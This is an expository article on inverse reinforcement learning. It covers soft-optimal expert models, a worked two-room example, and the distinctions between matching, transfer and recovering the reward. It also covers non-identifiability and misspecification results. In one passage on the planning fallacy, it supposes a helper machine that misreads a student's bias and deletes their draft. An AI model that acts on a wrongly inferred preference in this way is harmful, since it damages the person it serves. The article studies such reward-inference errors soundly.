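# Recovering an expert's reward function from limited demonstrations

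## Inverse reinforcement learning and three meanings of recovering a reward

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of working out what an expert, such as a driver, a helicopter pilot or a shopper, is trying to achieve from a record of what they did. IRL assumes that the expert tries to collect as much as possible of some quantity, called the reward, that we can't observe directly, and uses the record to estimate it. A machine can then pursue the estimated reward, or an economist can use it to predict what people would do under untried government policies.

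In ordinary reinforcement learning (RL), a designer supplies the reward and an algorithm searches for behaviour that collects a lot of it. A reward for chess is easy to write, with 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. A reward for driving is harder because a driver trades off many things at once. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) list some of them, including following distance, speed and a slight preference for the middle lane, and say that they drive competently but could not confidently write down how much weight each should get. In practice, engineers adjust a reward by hand until the behaviour looks right, but demonstrating the task is often easier.

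### States, actions and demonstrations

The usual framework is the Markov decision process. At each step the expert is in a state s and takes an action a. The dynamics, written p(s′|s, a), give the probability of each next state s′, and they depend only on the current state and action. The reward r(s, a) is a number attached to being in s and doing a. A policy π(a|s) gives the probability of each action in each state. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less, so the discounted return of a run of behaviour is

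r(s₀, a₀) + γ r(s₁, a₁) + γ² r(s₂, a₂) + …

The value of a state under a policy is the average discounted return from that state onward.

A demonstration, or expert trajectory, is a recorded sequence of the expert's states and actions. The problem is inverse because this record contains no rewards.

Behavioural cloning learns a policy from such a record without using rewards. It treats each recorded state as an input and the expert's action as the correct answer, and fits the policy by supervised learning, as one would train a program to label photographs. It requires no assumption that the expert wants anything. IRL instead fits a reward, and RL then turns that reward into a policy.

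### Where the problem came from

Control theorists posed the question first. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, trace it to Rudolf Kalman, who asked in 1964 when a linear control system is optimal. Engineers normally start from a cost and derive a controller. Kalman started from the controller and asked for a cost that would make it optimal, and his question grew into the field of inverse optimal control.

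Economists came to the problem separately. Daniel McFadden had modelled single choices by assuming that people maximise a utility that an outside observer sees only in part. In 1987 John Rust extended the model to sequences of choices, where each decision changes later options. Researchers in the resulting field, dynamic discrete choice, have always wanted to predict what people would do under changed conditions. Denmark, for instance, has long had one of the world's highest taxes on new cars, and the tax has varied little, so researchers could not predict the effect of a lower tax from past data alone. Kenneth Gillingham and colleagues estimated car buyers' preferences under the existing tax and then computed what the same buyers would do under other rates.

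In machine learning, the problem dates from Russell's (1998) *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)*. Russell had models of human and animal behaviour in mind as well as engineering, and he cited work by Rust and another economist, Thomas Sargent. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) characterised all the rewards under which a given policy is optimal and gave the first algorithms for choosing among them. Applications have since grown very large. Rawat and Rust describe a Google Maps project that fitted a reward with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24 per cent.

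Ng and Russell argued for inferring a reward, even when one ultimately needs a policy, because the reward is often "a much more parsimonious description of behavior" than the policy. Abbeel and Ng add that the whole of RL rests on the assumption that the reward is "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task". Arora and Doshi (2018), in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, explain the point about transfer, which they credit to Russell. A slight change in the dynamics, such as more noise, can make a policy useless while the reward stays the same.

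Abbeel and Ng tested the claim about compactness in a simulated grid of 128 by 128 cells, divided into 64 square regions, only a few of which carried any reward. A policy must specify an action for each of the 16,384 cells, while the reward takes only 64 numbers, most of them zero. Their method came close to the expert's performance after a few trajectories, while a method that copied the expert's action wherever it had seen one, and otherwise moved at random, needed far more. The comparison somewhat overstates the reward's advantage, because the experimenters gave their algorithm the region boundaries and the effects of each move. The argument as a whole also concerns the expert's true reward. An inferred reward has the same advantages only to the extent that the inference is correct, and many different rewards fit the same behaviour.

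### The soft-optimal expert

Inferring a reward from behaviour requires a rule that connects the two. Most current work assumes a soft-optimal expert, who maximises reward plus a bonus for randomness. It does so because people in the same recorded situation do different things, and a model in which the expert always takes the best action gives such a record a probability of zero.

The bonus is the entropy of the policy in each state, H = −Σₐ π(a|s) log π(a|s), multiplied by a number τ, the temperature. Entropy is zero when the expert is certain to take one action and largest when all actions are equally likely. Write V(s) for the most that the expert can expect from state s, bonuses included, and Q(s, a) for what it can expect after taking action a there:

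Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ E[V(s′) | s, a]

where E averages over the next state according to the dynamics. In each state the expert then picks the action probabilities that maximise the average of Q plus τH. Setting the derivative to zero, subject to the probabilities adding up to one, gives log π(a|s) = Q(s, a)/τ plus a constant that is the same for every action. Hence

π(a|s) = exp(Q(s, a)/τ) / Σ_b exp(Q(s, b)/τ)

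and putting these probabilities back into the objective yields

V(s) = τ log Σₐ exp(Q(s, a)/τ).

Together with the definition of Q, this line is the soft Bellman equation. The expert is more likely to choose better actions, though never certain to, and the log-odds between two actions are the difference in their Q values divided by the temperature τ. The expert becomes an exact maximiser as τ falls towards zero, and its choices approach uniform randomness as τ grows.

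Kang (2026) proves in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* that the equation has exactly one solution for a given reward, because each substitution of the current estimate into the right-hand side shrinks the error to at most γ times its previous size. The reward therefore determines behaviour unambiguously.

Economists derive the same formulas from a different model, in which the decision-maker never randomises. Before each choice, the appeal of every option receives a shock that the observer cannot see, and the decision-maker takes the best option with the shocks included. If the shocks follow a Gumbel distribution (a bell-like curve with a longer right tail) with mean zero and unit scale, Kang shows that this model and the entropy model at temperature 1 produce the same Q values, the same policy and the same distribution of trajectories, so observing the expert cannot distinguish them.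 Rawat and Rust prefer the economists' model because it is unclear why a person should care about the entropy of a policy. The choice of model changes what an inferior action means, since the entropy model treats it as a loss the expert accepts in order to randomise, while the economists' model assumes the expert had a reason for it that nobody recorded.

### Two rooms and two buttons

A house has two rooms, Left and Right, each with the same two buttons. In either room, button 1 puts the expert in Right for the next step and button 2 puts it in Left. The expert receives a reward of 1 for each step that begins in Right and 0 for each that begins in Left. The discount factor is 0.5 and the temperature is 1.

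The buttons do the same thing in both rooms, so the future looks identical from either once the current step's payment is set aside. In symbols,

V(Right) = 1 + log(exp(0.5 V(Right)) + exp(0.5 V(Left)))

V(Left) = 0 + log(exp(0.5 V(Right)) + exp(0.5 V(Left)))

and subtracting one line from the other leaves V(Right) − V(Left) = 1. Button 1 leads to the room worth 1 more, one step later, so its Q value exceeds that of button 2 by 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. With a temperature of 1 the log-odds in favour of button 1 are also 0.5, and the probability of pressing it is 1/(1 + exp(−0.5)), or 62.2 per cent, in both rooms.

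The full solution is V(Right) ≈ 2.95 and V(Left) ≈ 1.95. About 1.33 of Left's value is entropy bonus, and only 0.62 is expected reward. An expert that started in Left and always pressed button 1 would collect a reward of exactly 1.

A perfect maximiser presses button 1 every time, whether the reward for Right is 1 or 100, so its behaviour doesn't show the size of the reward. The soft-optimal expert presses button 1 in 62.2 per cent of steps when the reward is 1, and would press it in 73.1 per cent if the reward were 2. But the frequency also depends on the temperature. At a temperature of 0.5, a reward of 1 also produces 73.1 per cent.

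### Matching, transfer and the reward itself

Suppose a learner has watched this expert for a long time. "Recovering the reward" could then mean three things, which differ a good deal in difficulty.

The least demanding meaning is matching, which requires the learner to do as well as the expert in the environment where the expert gave its demonstrations. Behavioural cloning can do this without using a reward. A cloned policy that presses button 1 in 62.2 per cent of steps in either room is indistinguishable from the expert as long as the house stays the same.

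Now an electrician swaps the wires, so that button 1 leads to Left and button 2 to Right. The clone still chooses button 1, now the wrong one, 62.2 per cent of the time. Starting from Left, its expected discounted reward drops from 0.62 to 0.38, whereas always pressing button 2 would earn 1. A learner that had inferred that Right gives a reward and Left does not could plan again with the new wiring and earn the full 1. This is called transfer, which means optimising the learned reward in an environment other than the one demonstrated and doing well by the expert's true reward. The Danish tax study needed transfer, as would a self-driving car whose makers fitted its reward to city traffic and then sent it into the countryside. Rawat and Rust warn that such a car may fail there if the fitted reward mixes the driver's preferences with the dynamics of the city.

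"Doing well" here refers to value. Arora and Doshi explain that when two policies differ in only one state, one can still be much better than the other if choosing the right action there decides the outcome, while policies that differ in many states can be equally good. They therefore compare the value each policy achieves under the expert's true reward. This requires knowing the true reward, so the measure can be used only in experiments where somebody set it beforehand.

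The most demanding meaning is obtaining the reward itself, up to changes that make no difference. Adding 10 to the reward of every step in the two-room house is such a change, because it raises every value by 20 and leaves all the comparisons between buttons unchanged. Multiplying the reward by a positive number does not change what a perfect maximiser would do, in this house or any other, but it does change the soft-optimal expert's frequencies unless the temperature is multiplied by the same number.

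A learner that has the reward in this sense can transfer it to any environment whose dynamics it knows and can plan in. Successful transfer to a new environment doesn't imply that the learner has the reward in this sense, because the learned reward may be badly wrong about a state that never comes up there. Matching the expert guarantees neither transfer nor recovery of the reward in this sense.

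### Matching without the reward

Abbeel and Ng's method is the classic example of how matching can succeed while the reward stays unknown. They describe each state by k features, numbers between 0 and 1 such as "in the right lane" or "has just hit a car", and assume that the true reward is a weighted sum of them, w\*·φ(s). The absolute values of the weights add up to at most 1. For any policy π, let μ(π) be the vector of discounted feature counts, which is how much of each feature the policy accumulates on average, with later steps counting for less. The policy's expected return is then w\*·μ(π).

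It follows that a learner whose feature counts lie within a distance ε of the expert's has a return within ε of the expert's, whatever w\* is:

|w\*·μ(learner) − w\*·μ(expert)| ≤ ‖w\*‖ ‖μ(learner) − μ(expert)‖ ≤ ε

The bound holds for every permitted set of weights at once, so the learner never has to find out which one is true.

The algorithm starts with an arbitrary policy. In each round, it finds the weights under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the widest margin, uses RL to find the best policy for those weights, and adds that policy to the collection. It stops when the widest margin is at most ε. It then mixes the collected policies, choosing one at random at the start of each run, so that the average feature counts come as close as possible to the expert's. Abbeel and Ng prove that the algorithm stops after a limited number of rounds and that (2k/(ε(1 − γ))²) log(2k/δ)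 expert trajectories are enough for the guarantee to hold with probability 1 − δ, regardless of the number of states. If the true reward is not exactly a weighted sum of the features, the loss in performance is at most proportional to the largest discrepancy between the two.

In the two-room house the method needs one feature, equal to 1 in Right and 0 in Left. When the expert starts in Left, its discounted count of this feature is 0.622. Suppose the algorithm begins with the policy that always presses button 2, whose count is 0. The expert beats this policy by the widest margin when the weight on Right is +1, and the best policy for that weight always presses button 1, with a count of 1. The expert's count lies between those of the two policies, so no weight puts the expert ahead of both. The widest margin is zero, at a weight of zero, and the algorithm stops. Its final mixture makes one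 random choice at the start, then presses button 1 forever with probability 0.622 and button 2 forever otherwise.

This learner matches the expert's feature count and return exactly, but it does not behave like the expert, who switches between buttons all the time. The run also didn't settle on the expert's reward. The last weight it computed gives zero reward in both rooms, and the mixture combines the best policy for a reward that favours Right with the best policy for one that favours Left. After the electrician's visit, the learner does as badly as the clone.

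Abbeel and Ng say that their algorithm need not recover the underlying reward, and their driving experiment illustrates this. One of them drove a simulated car for two minutes in each of five styles, some deliberately bad, and the algorithm learned a controller for each. The experiment had no true reward to score against, and the experimenters picked the final policies by inspection, so the finding that the controllers reproduced the styles is qualitative. Many of the learned weights look sensible. For the considerate style, they are negative for collisions and for leaving the road, and highest for the right-hand lane, which the driver preferred in that style.

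The fifth style was to stay in the middle lane and ignore all other cars. The demonstrator and the learned controller both spent 100 per cent of the time in the middle lane. The learned weights were 0.81 for the middle lane, −0.28 for the left lane, −0.51 for the right lane and about −0.01 for driving off the road on either side. The two minutes of driving gave no evidence about how the alternatives to the middle lane compare, because the demonstrator never used any of them. If the middle lane were closed, a car that planned by these weights would drive off the road rather than use either of the open lanes.

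## Checking whether the expert's behaviour follows from a reward

An IRL algorithm returns a reward for any demonstrations it receives, even those of a person with no particular goal. Anyone who plans to rely on that reward therefore needs some reason to believe that the behaviour came from a reward.

### What the assumption contains

The statement that an expert was maximising a latent reward combines several claims, and each can fail on its own.

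The expert's reward must be expressible in terms of the recorded states and actions. Suppose the two-room expert moves to Right in the evenings because Left gets cold, and the record contains rooms and buttons but no times. The expert's reward then depends on the hour, so no function of room and button can express it. The economists' model allows for some unrecorded influences by adding a hidden shock to each option. But Rawat and Rust note that researchers normally assume these shocks are independent from one step to the next, a restrictive assumption that makes computation easier. The evening cold violates this assumption because it lasts for many steps.

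The reward also has to stay the same throughout the demonstrations. If we pool equal numbers of trajectories from one expert who receives 1 per step in Right and another who receives 1 per step in Left, button 1 accounts for half of all presses and the fitted reward is zero. That reward describes someone who is indifferent between the rooms, which neither expert is. Long trajectories would reveal the mistake, because button 1 would make up about 62 per cent of the presses in some and 38 per cent in others, whereas a single indifferent expert would stay near 50 per cent in all of them.

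The expert must then optimise the reward, at least softly, and the learner must know the temperature, the discount factor and what the expert believes about the dynamics. In the two-room house, let r be the extra reward for a step in Right, and let q be the probability, in the expert's mind, that a button does what it really does and not the opposite. The log-odds of pressing button 1 are then

γ(2q − 1)r/τ

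and the record shows only that this expression equals 0.5. The expert described so far satisfies it, with γ = 0.5, q = 1, r = 1 and τ = 1. So does an expert who receives 2 per step in Right but trusts the buttons only three times in four. So does one who dislikes Right (r = −1) and has the wiring exactly backwards (q = 0).

Economists usually assume rational expectations, meaning that the expert's beliefs match the true frequencies, which researchers can estimate from data. They also often fix the discount factor in advance. When the reward is known, researchers can instead infer the beliefs. Rawat and Rust cite work by Anderson and colleagues on professional tennis servers, whose reward can reasonably be taken as 1 for winning a game and 0 for losing it. With that reward fixed, and with some restrictions on the form of the beliefs, researchers can infer what a server believes about the chances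 of winning from the server's choice of direction.

### A test that no behaviour can fail

Suppose now that the learner knows the temperature, the discount factor and the dynamics, and sees the expert's policy exactly. If the reward may be any function of state and action, the learner still can't find evidence against the assumption. Rawat and Rust give the reason for a temperature of 1, and it holds for any temperature. Take as the reward

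r̂(s, a) = τ log π(a|s)

and try V = 0 in the soft Bellman equation. The right-hand side becomes τ log Σₐ π(a|s) = τ log 1 = 0, so V = 0 is the solution. Then Q equals r̂, and the soft-optimal policy is exp(log π(a|s)), which is the observed policy. The construction works for every policy that gives each action some chance, whatever the discount factor and the dynamics. It would work for somebody who chose buttons by rolling a die.

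For the two-room expert, this reward is −0.47 for pressing button 1 and −0.97 for pressing button 2, in either room. It only restates the expert's behaviour. After the electrician swaps the wires, a soft-optimal agent with this reward still presses button 1 in 62.2 per cent of steps, the same rate as the clone. So when the reward is unrestricted, a perfect fit in one environment is not evidence that the expert was maximising anything.

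Assuming that the reward depends only on the room makes a prediction that the expert's behaviour could contradict. The buttons do the same thing in both rooms, so under any room-only reward a soft-optimal expert presses each button as often in Left as in Right, whatever the reward's size, the discount factor or the temperature. If the expert presses button 1 in 62 per cent of steps in Left and 30 per cent in Right, the assumptions of a room-only reward and soft optimality can't both be true, but the record isn't enough to tell which is false. Observing the expert in several environments provides further tests, because a single reward then has to explain the behaviour in all of them.

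### Planners and rewards

These tests assume that the expert tries to get more reward rather than less. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what an observer can learn without any such assumption. They model a person as a reward R and a planner p, which turns a reward into a policy and includes all the person's biases. Behaviour is the planner applied to the reward, p(R) = π. They consider the best case for the observer, who already knows π and the environment perfectly, and they take π to be deterministic.

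Even then, the policy doesn't rule out any reward, because a planner could ignore the reward it is given and always output π. The table gives four explanations for why a person in the two-room house always presses button 1.

| Planner | Reward | Button the person presses after the wires change | What a helper would try to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximises reward | 1 per step in Right | 2 | Keep the person in Right |
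| Minimises reward | 1 per step in Left | 2 | Keep the person in Left |
| Takes the best immediate reward | 1 per press of button 1 | 1 | Press button 1 |
| Ignores reward and presses button 1 | None | 1 | Nothing |

The electrician's visit would show whether the person's behaviour follows the rooms or the buttons. But no observation can distinguish the maximiser who likes Right from the minimiser who likes Left, because they act alike in every possible house. A helper who mistakes the maximiser for the minimiser will keep the person in the wrong room indefinitely. Armstrong and Mindermann contrast this with the better-known ambiguities of IRL, which an observer can remove by watching an optimal expert in enough different environments. They also apply a theorem by Everitt and colleagues to show that, whatever policy the helper adopts, the person might have a reward under which the policy's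 regret (its shortfall from the best achievable value) is at least half the largest regret possible.

Armstrong and Mindermann spend most of their paper showing why choosing the simplest explanation fails here. They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs the planner and the reward. Given the simplest pair that produces π, a program can compute π by running that planner on that reward, which needs very little extra code. A few more lines turn π into the pair "always do π, for no reward", or into the pair "take the best immediate reward, where doing what π does earns 1". The complexity of these degenerate pairs is therefore within a small constant of the minimum. The minimiser is no more complex, since it takes only two minus signs, one on the planner and one on the reward. In some programming languages the complexities compare differently,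 so the result holds for "reasonable" languages, a term nobody has fully defined.

This proves that the degenerate pairs are about as simple as any explanation can be. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture, but don't prove, that the intended explanation is more complex. In support, they point out that a realistic account of a person has to specify the strength of every bias. For example, irrelevant numbers shift what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. People also disagree across cultures, and sometimes with their own earlier opinions, about which choices are rational, so any division of behaviour into aims and mistakes adds information that the behaviour doesn't contain.

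The conjecture is plausible, but the shortest program for somebody's behaviour might happen to compute it from something like aims and a planning procedure. Even the degenerate explanation would then contain those parts, and an observer might find them there. The observer would still face the problem that reversing the signs of both the aims and the planning procedure gives the same behaviour.

### Doing better than the expert

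The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano reached a similar view from a more practical direction in an essay on what he calls the easy goal inference problem. Given unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations, the problem is to find any reasonable approximation to what that person wants. Christiano considers it far from solved, even for a person making fairly simple decisions in a toy world.

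Predictive accuracy, the usual measure of a good model, stops being useful here because a perfectly accurate model of a person reproduces the person's mistakes too. A machine meant to do better must distinguish the mistakes from the rest of the behaviour, which is why Christiano calls the error model "the main affair". The error models in use are very simple, such as random noise biased towards better actions. He doubts that a realistic one would be any easier to write down than a complete model of human behaviour.

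He makes an exception for narrow domains, where people are roughly rational and a simple error model is roughly right. His examples are driving from one point to another, where the approach can work, and designing a city, where it probably can't. Most of the successful applications of IRL, including route recommendation, are in narrow domains. How much the error model matters also depends on what the learner has to do. A learner that only has to match the expert can copy the expert's mistakes, but one that has to transfer to a new environment will keep pursuing any mistake it has interpreted as a preference.

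### Assumptions about people

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the learner needs normative assumptions, which are beliefs about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. The learner can't get these from observation alone. People evidently share some of them, since they often agree about each other's aims and mistakes. Soft optimality is one such assumption, and it rules out the minimiser. Its weakness is that it treats mistakes as random, when people's mistakes are often systematic.

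*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a graduate student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline after several late nights. Most people would recognise the planning fallacy, the habit of underestimating how long a task will take. A learner that assumes mistakes are random cannot tell whether the student meant to finish earlier or later. Assuming the wrong bias can be worse. If the learner attributes the episode to overvaluing immediate rewards, it may infer that the student enjoys writing through the night, and a machine trying to help might then delete the draft so that the student can do it again.

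A learner that models a bias correctly, however, can learn from an expert's failures. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, by Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, models people as planners who alternate between brief planning and acting, which lets a program infer a goal from a failed attempt. A biased expert can even reveal more about the reward than a rational one. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), a rational person stays away from a hole whatever the rewards nearby are worth, so the choice reveals nothing about them. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the larger reward, so the observer learns which reward is larger.

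All of this depends on knowing the bias. Shah and colleagues tried to learn the bias from data by training a neural network to act as the planner. To get around Armstrong and Mindermann's result, they assumed that a person plans the same way across similar tasks. That assumption still permits the minimiser, so they added one of two others. In one version, the learner knows the rewards for some tasks, learns the planner from those, and then infers the rewards for the rest. The other version assumes that the person is close to optimal, and training keeps the planner near optimality while learning the planner and the rewards together.

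They tried both on simulated people who moved around a grid with good and bad locations. Some of these people were overconfident or overcautious about slipping, some looked only a few steps ahead, and some gave in to small rewards on the way to larger ones. Learning the planner helped compared with assuming the wrong bias. But the neural network was a much less accurate planner than an exact algorithm, and the loss from this inaccuracy was much larger than the gain, so an exact planner with a slightly wrong model of the person did better. That finding concerns the neural planners of 2019. Better ones would narrow the gap, but the methods would still need known rewards or near-optimal people.

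### What a wrong assumption costs

In the two-room house, if rewards depend only on the room and beliefs are correct, the learner computes r = 0.5τ/γ from the observed log-odds, where τ is the temperature it assumes and γ is the discount factor. The correct values, τ = 1 and γ = 0.5, give r = 1. A learner that wrongly assumes a discount factor of 0.9 but has the right temperature gets 0.56, and one that wrongly assumes a temperature of 2 but has the right discount factor gets 2.

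In either case the learner has still learned that the expert prefers Right, and it would perform perfectly in a rewired version of the same house. The errors show up when it has to weigh the learned reward against something else. Suppose a new house offers a step in Right two steps later in exchange for giving up 0.3 reward now. To the expert the step is worth 0.5² × 1 = 0.25, so the expert declines. The learner with the wrong discount factor values it at 0.9² × 0.56 = 0.45 and accepts. The learner with the wrong temperature values it at 0.5² × 2 = 0.5 and also accepts.

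Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out in general which mistakes of this kind a learner can make without harm. They consider a learner with unlimited data and ask whether its reward ranks all policies in the same order as the true reward, or at least has the same optimal policies. If the learner assumes the expert is a perfect maximiser, it is not robust to any departure from that assumption. If it assumes the expert is soft-optimal, a wrong temperature leaves the ranking intact, as in the two-room house, but any other mistake can change it. Boltzmann rationality, a closely related model, applies the same exponential formula to Q values that leave out the entropy bonus. It is robust to more mistakes, because the learned reward has the right optimal policies as long as the real expert tries every action and chooses the best ones most often.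 None of the three models is robust to a wrong discount factor or wrong dynamics.

That analysis did not distinguish small errors from large ones. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, therefore measured errors with a distance between rewards that Skalse and other colleagues had introduced in 2023. This distance is 0 when two rewards rank all policies identically and never exceeds 1. Even an arbitrarily small error in the discount factor or the dynamics can leave the learned reward at a distance of 0.5 from the true one.

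The two-room house shows how a small error in the discount factor can do so much damage. Suppose the learner assumes a discount factor of 0.51 when the true one is 0.5, and its rewards can depend on buttons as well as rooms. One reward function that fits the record perfectly gives 100.98 for each step in Right and a penalty of 51 for each press of button 1. At the learner's discount factor, pressing button 1 incurs the penalty of 51 now and brings in 0.51 × 100.98 = 51.5 a step later. The net gain is 0.5, which reproduces the observed frequencies. At the true discount factor, the press brings in only 50.49, for a net loss of 0.51, so the best plan is to stay in Left permanently. Potential shaping produces reward functions like this one, here by adding a reward for being in a room and subtracting an offsetting amount on the way in. They are harmless only at the discount factor used to build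 them.

So the damage requires both a small error and the freedom to choose a very strange reward. A learner restricted to room-only rewards would have made the same error about the discount factor and inferred 0.98 instead of 1. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that restricting the rewards may avoid some of their negative results, but warn that the true reward must then satisfy the restriction.

Their other main result is that no model in which behaviour changes continuously with the reward is safe against small errors in the observed policy itself, such as those caused by a limited number of demonstrations. An expert with a reward of 0.01 for Right presses button 1 in 50.1 per cent of steps, and one with a reward of −0.01 presses it in 49.9 per cent. A slight miscount can make one look like the other, yet the distance between their rewards is the maximum, because the two rewards rank every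 pair of policies in opposite ways. Confusing them is less serious than the maximum distance implies, since neither expert cares much about the outcome. The distance ignores the size of a reward, so it counts a mistake about a nearly indifferent person as heavily as one about somebody with strong preferences.

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, are more optimistic. They measure the error in the parameters θ of the reward, and they too begin with bad news. For any set of demonstrations with continuous actions, they can construct an expert who behaves almost exactly as the learner assumes and whose reward the learner nevertheless gets badly wrong. The construction changes the expert's behaviour at precisely the actions in the record, and they consider such a coincidence unlikely in practice. Their main result assumes that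 the logarithm of each action's probability, seen as a function of θ, is a dome with a curvature of at least c. Under this condition, known as strong log-concavity, the expected squared error in θ is at most

(2/c) × the average KL divergence between the expert's real policy and the assumed one

where the KL divergence measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are, and the average runs over the states that the expert visits. A better model of the expert then gives a tighter guarantee on the reward. If the learner has only the discount factor wrong, the divergence is at most proportional to the size of the mistake. The constant can be very large, however. With two actions, rewards of at most 1 and discount factors near 0.99, it is about 40,000.

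Their experiments support the general pattern. In three small grids, simulated experts chose between a nearby reward of 1 and a more distant goal of unknown value, with lava in the way and a 30 per cent chance of moving in an unintended direction. Some underestimated this chance and others were short-sighted. The error in the inferred value of the goal grew gradually with the strength of the bias. The researchers then asked ten people to play Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft, and trained a policy to imitate them. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they reached the pad. As the researchers moved their assumed model of the player from a near-perfect pilot towards this imitation, their estimate of the pad's location steadily improved.

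Each experiment had only one unknown number. The researchers improved their models of the human players by mixing in a policy trained on those same players, which a learner with a new expert would not have. Hong and colleagues also assume that the demonstrations single out one best reward. This largely explains their disagreement with Skalse and Abate over small errors in the discount factor, since the reward that gave a penalty of 51 for pressing button 1 was one of infinitely many that fitted equally well. If something other than the demonstrations has already ruled out such rewards, a small mistake about the expert usually causes only a small error in the inferred reward. Otherwise, a model of the expert that is less than perfectly accurate can't guarantee this.

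### Demonstrators who fall short by a known amount

Another approach limits the total reward the expert loses through mistakes, without modelling the mistakes themselves. It starts from the feasible reward set, the set of all rewards under which the expert's behaviour is optimal. Using this set directly gives a poor answer for the two-room expert. A perfect maximiser would mix the two buttons only if they were equally good, so the only feasible rewards that depend on the room alone are those that are equal in both rooms.

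Now suppose someone tells the learner that the expert may fall short of the best possible return by up to 0.4. If Right gives a reward of 1 per step, the expert's return starting from Left is 0.62 out of a possible 1, a shortfall of 0.38. If Left gives a reward of 1 per step instead, the expert's return is 1.38 out of a possible 2, a shortfall of 0.62. The limit of 0.4 therefore allows only the first reward, whereas a limit of 0.7 would allow both. *Reward Compatibility* (Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli, 2025) uses the shortfall to grade how compatible each reward is with the demonstrations, instead of classifying rewards as simply possible or impossible.

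Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, extend the idea to several imperfect demonstrators. Each has a declared limit on its shortfall, and the learner keeps only the rewards under which every demonstrator stays within its limit, so adding demonstrators can only shrink the set. They prove that the remaining rewards can come close to making the true optimal policy optimal even if all the demonstrators are poor, provided that every seriously wrong reward, if it were the true one, would put at least one demonstrator over its limit. They also construct cases in which a soft-optimal model with a separate temperature for each demonstrator keeps an error of fixed size, although the declared limits and the demonstrations together nearly determine the answer. Fitting by likelihood tends to assign high reward to whatever the demonstrators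 did often, which may be wrong when they are imperfect.

Someone must supply the limits on the demonstrators' shortfalls, and if one is too strict, it rules out the true reward. The learner can't detect this error by checking whether any rewards remain, because a reward that is the same for everything gives every demonstrator a shortfall of zero and is never ruled out.

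## Working out which rewards the demonstrations cannot tell apart

If the learner has the right model of the expert, including the temperature and the discount factor, and can watch indefinitely in one environment, it can learn the expert's policy and the environment's dynamics by counting. The fraction of visits to state s on which the expert takes action a converges to π(a|s), and the frequencies of the next states after each state-action pair converge to the transition probabilities. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) notes that this works for a soft-optimal expert if every state can be reached from every other, because the expert tries every action and so keeps returning to every state.

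Once the learner knows the expert's policy and the environment's dynamics, more demonstrations from that environment add no information about the reward. Researchers call a reward identifiable if unlimited data of a given kind would determine it uniquely, or uniquely up to a harmless change such as an added constant. Demonstrations from a single environment are usually consistent with many rewards that differ by more than a constant.

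### An expert who always takes the best action

Take first a perfect maximiser who always does the same thing in a given state and whose reward depends only on the state. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* describes every reward that fits such an expert. Number the actions in each state so that the expert's choice is always action 1. Let P₁ be the matrix of transition probabilities under action 1, with a row for each current state and a column for each next state, let P_a be the same for another action a, and let R be the list of rewards. The expert's values satisfy V = R + γP₁V, so V = (I − γP₁)⁻¹R, where I is the identity matrix. The current state pays the same whatever the expert does, so action 1 is best if it leads to at least as much value as any alternative, P₁V ≥ P_aV. Substituting for V gives

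(P₁ − P_a)(I − γP₁)⁻¹R ≥ 0 for every other action a.

The learner knows every term to the left of R, so each state and each alternative action gives one linear inequality in R. Any reward that is the same in every state, including zero, satisfies all of these inequalities because it makes every behaviour optimal, including the expert's. Multiplying a solution by a positive number gives another solution, and so does adding two solutions. Ng and Russell called the existence of so many solutions "degeneracy".

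For an expert in the two-room house who always presses button 1, the inequalities reduce to R(Right) ≥ R(Left). If the reward for Left is 0, the behaviour shows only that the reward for Right is at least 0. To conclude that it is positive, the learner has to assume that the expert would have used both buttons had they been equally good. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) make this assumption when they analyse optimal experts in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. Even with this assumption, the size of the reward for Right stays unknown.

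An expert who always stays put, pressing button 1 in Right and button 2 in Left, reveals even less. Staying in Right is optimal only if the reward there is at least as high as in Left, and staying in Left is optimal only if the reverse holds. The two rooms must therefore have equal rewards, which makes every other behaviour optimal too. In *On the Correctness and Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Komanduru and Honorio (2019) separate problems like this one from those in which some reward makes the expert's actions strictly better than the alternatives. A constant reward always fits, so a third case they list, in which only a reward of zero fits, can't arise.

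The set of solutions grows if the reward may depend on the action as well. Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli (2023), in *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give a formula for the feasible reward set, the rewards under which the expert's behaviour is optimal, in tasks with a fixed number of steps and bounded rewards. With discounting and without the bounds, it becomes

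r(s, a) = V(s) − γ E[V(s′) | s, a] − A(s, a)

where V can be any function of the state, and A is zero for actions the expert takes and zero or more for the rest. The formula follows from the definition of Q. An action that an optimal expert takes must have a Q value equal to V(s), while an action it never takes may fall short by any amount A. How often the expert takes an action makes no difference, because an optimal expert takes an action at all only if nothing beats it.

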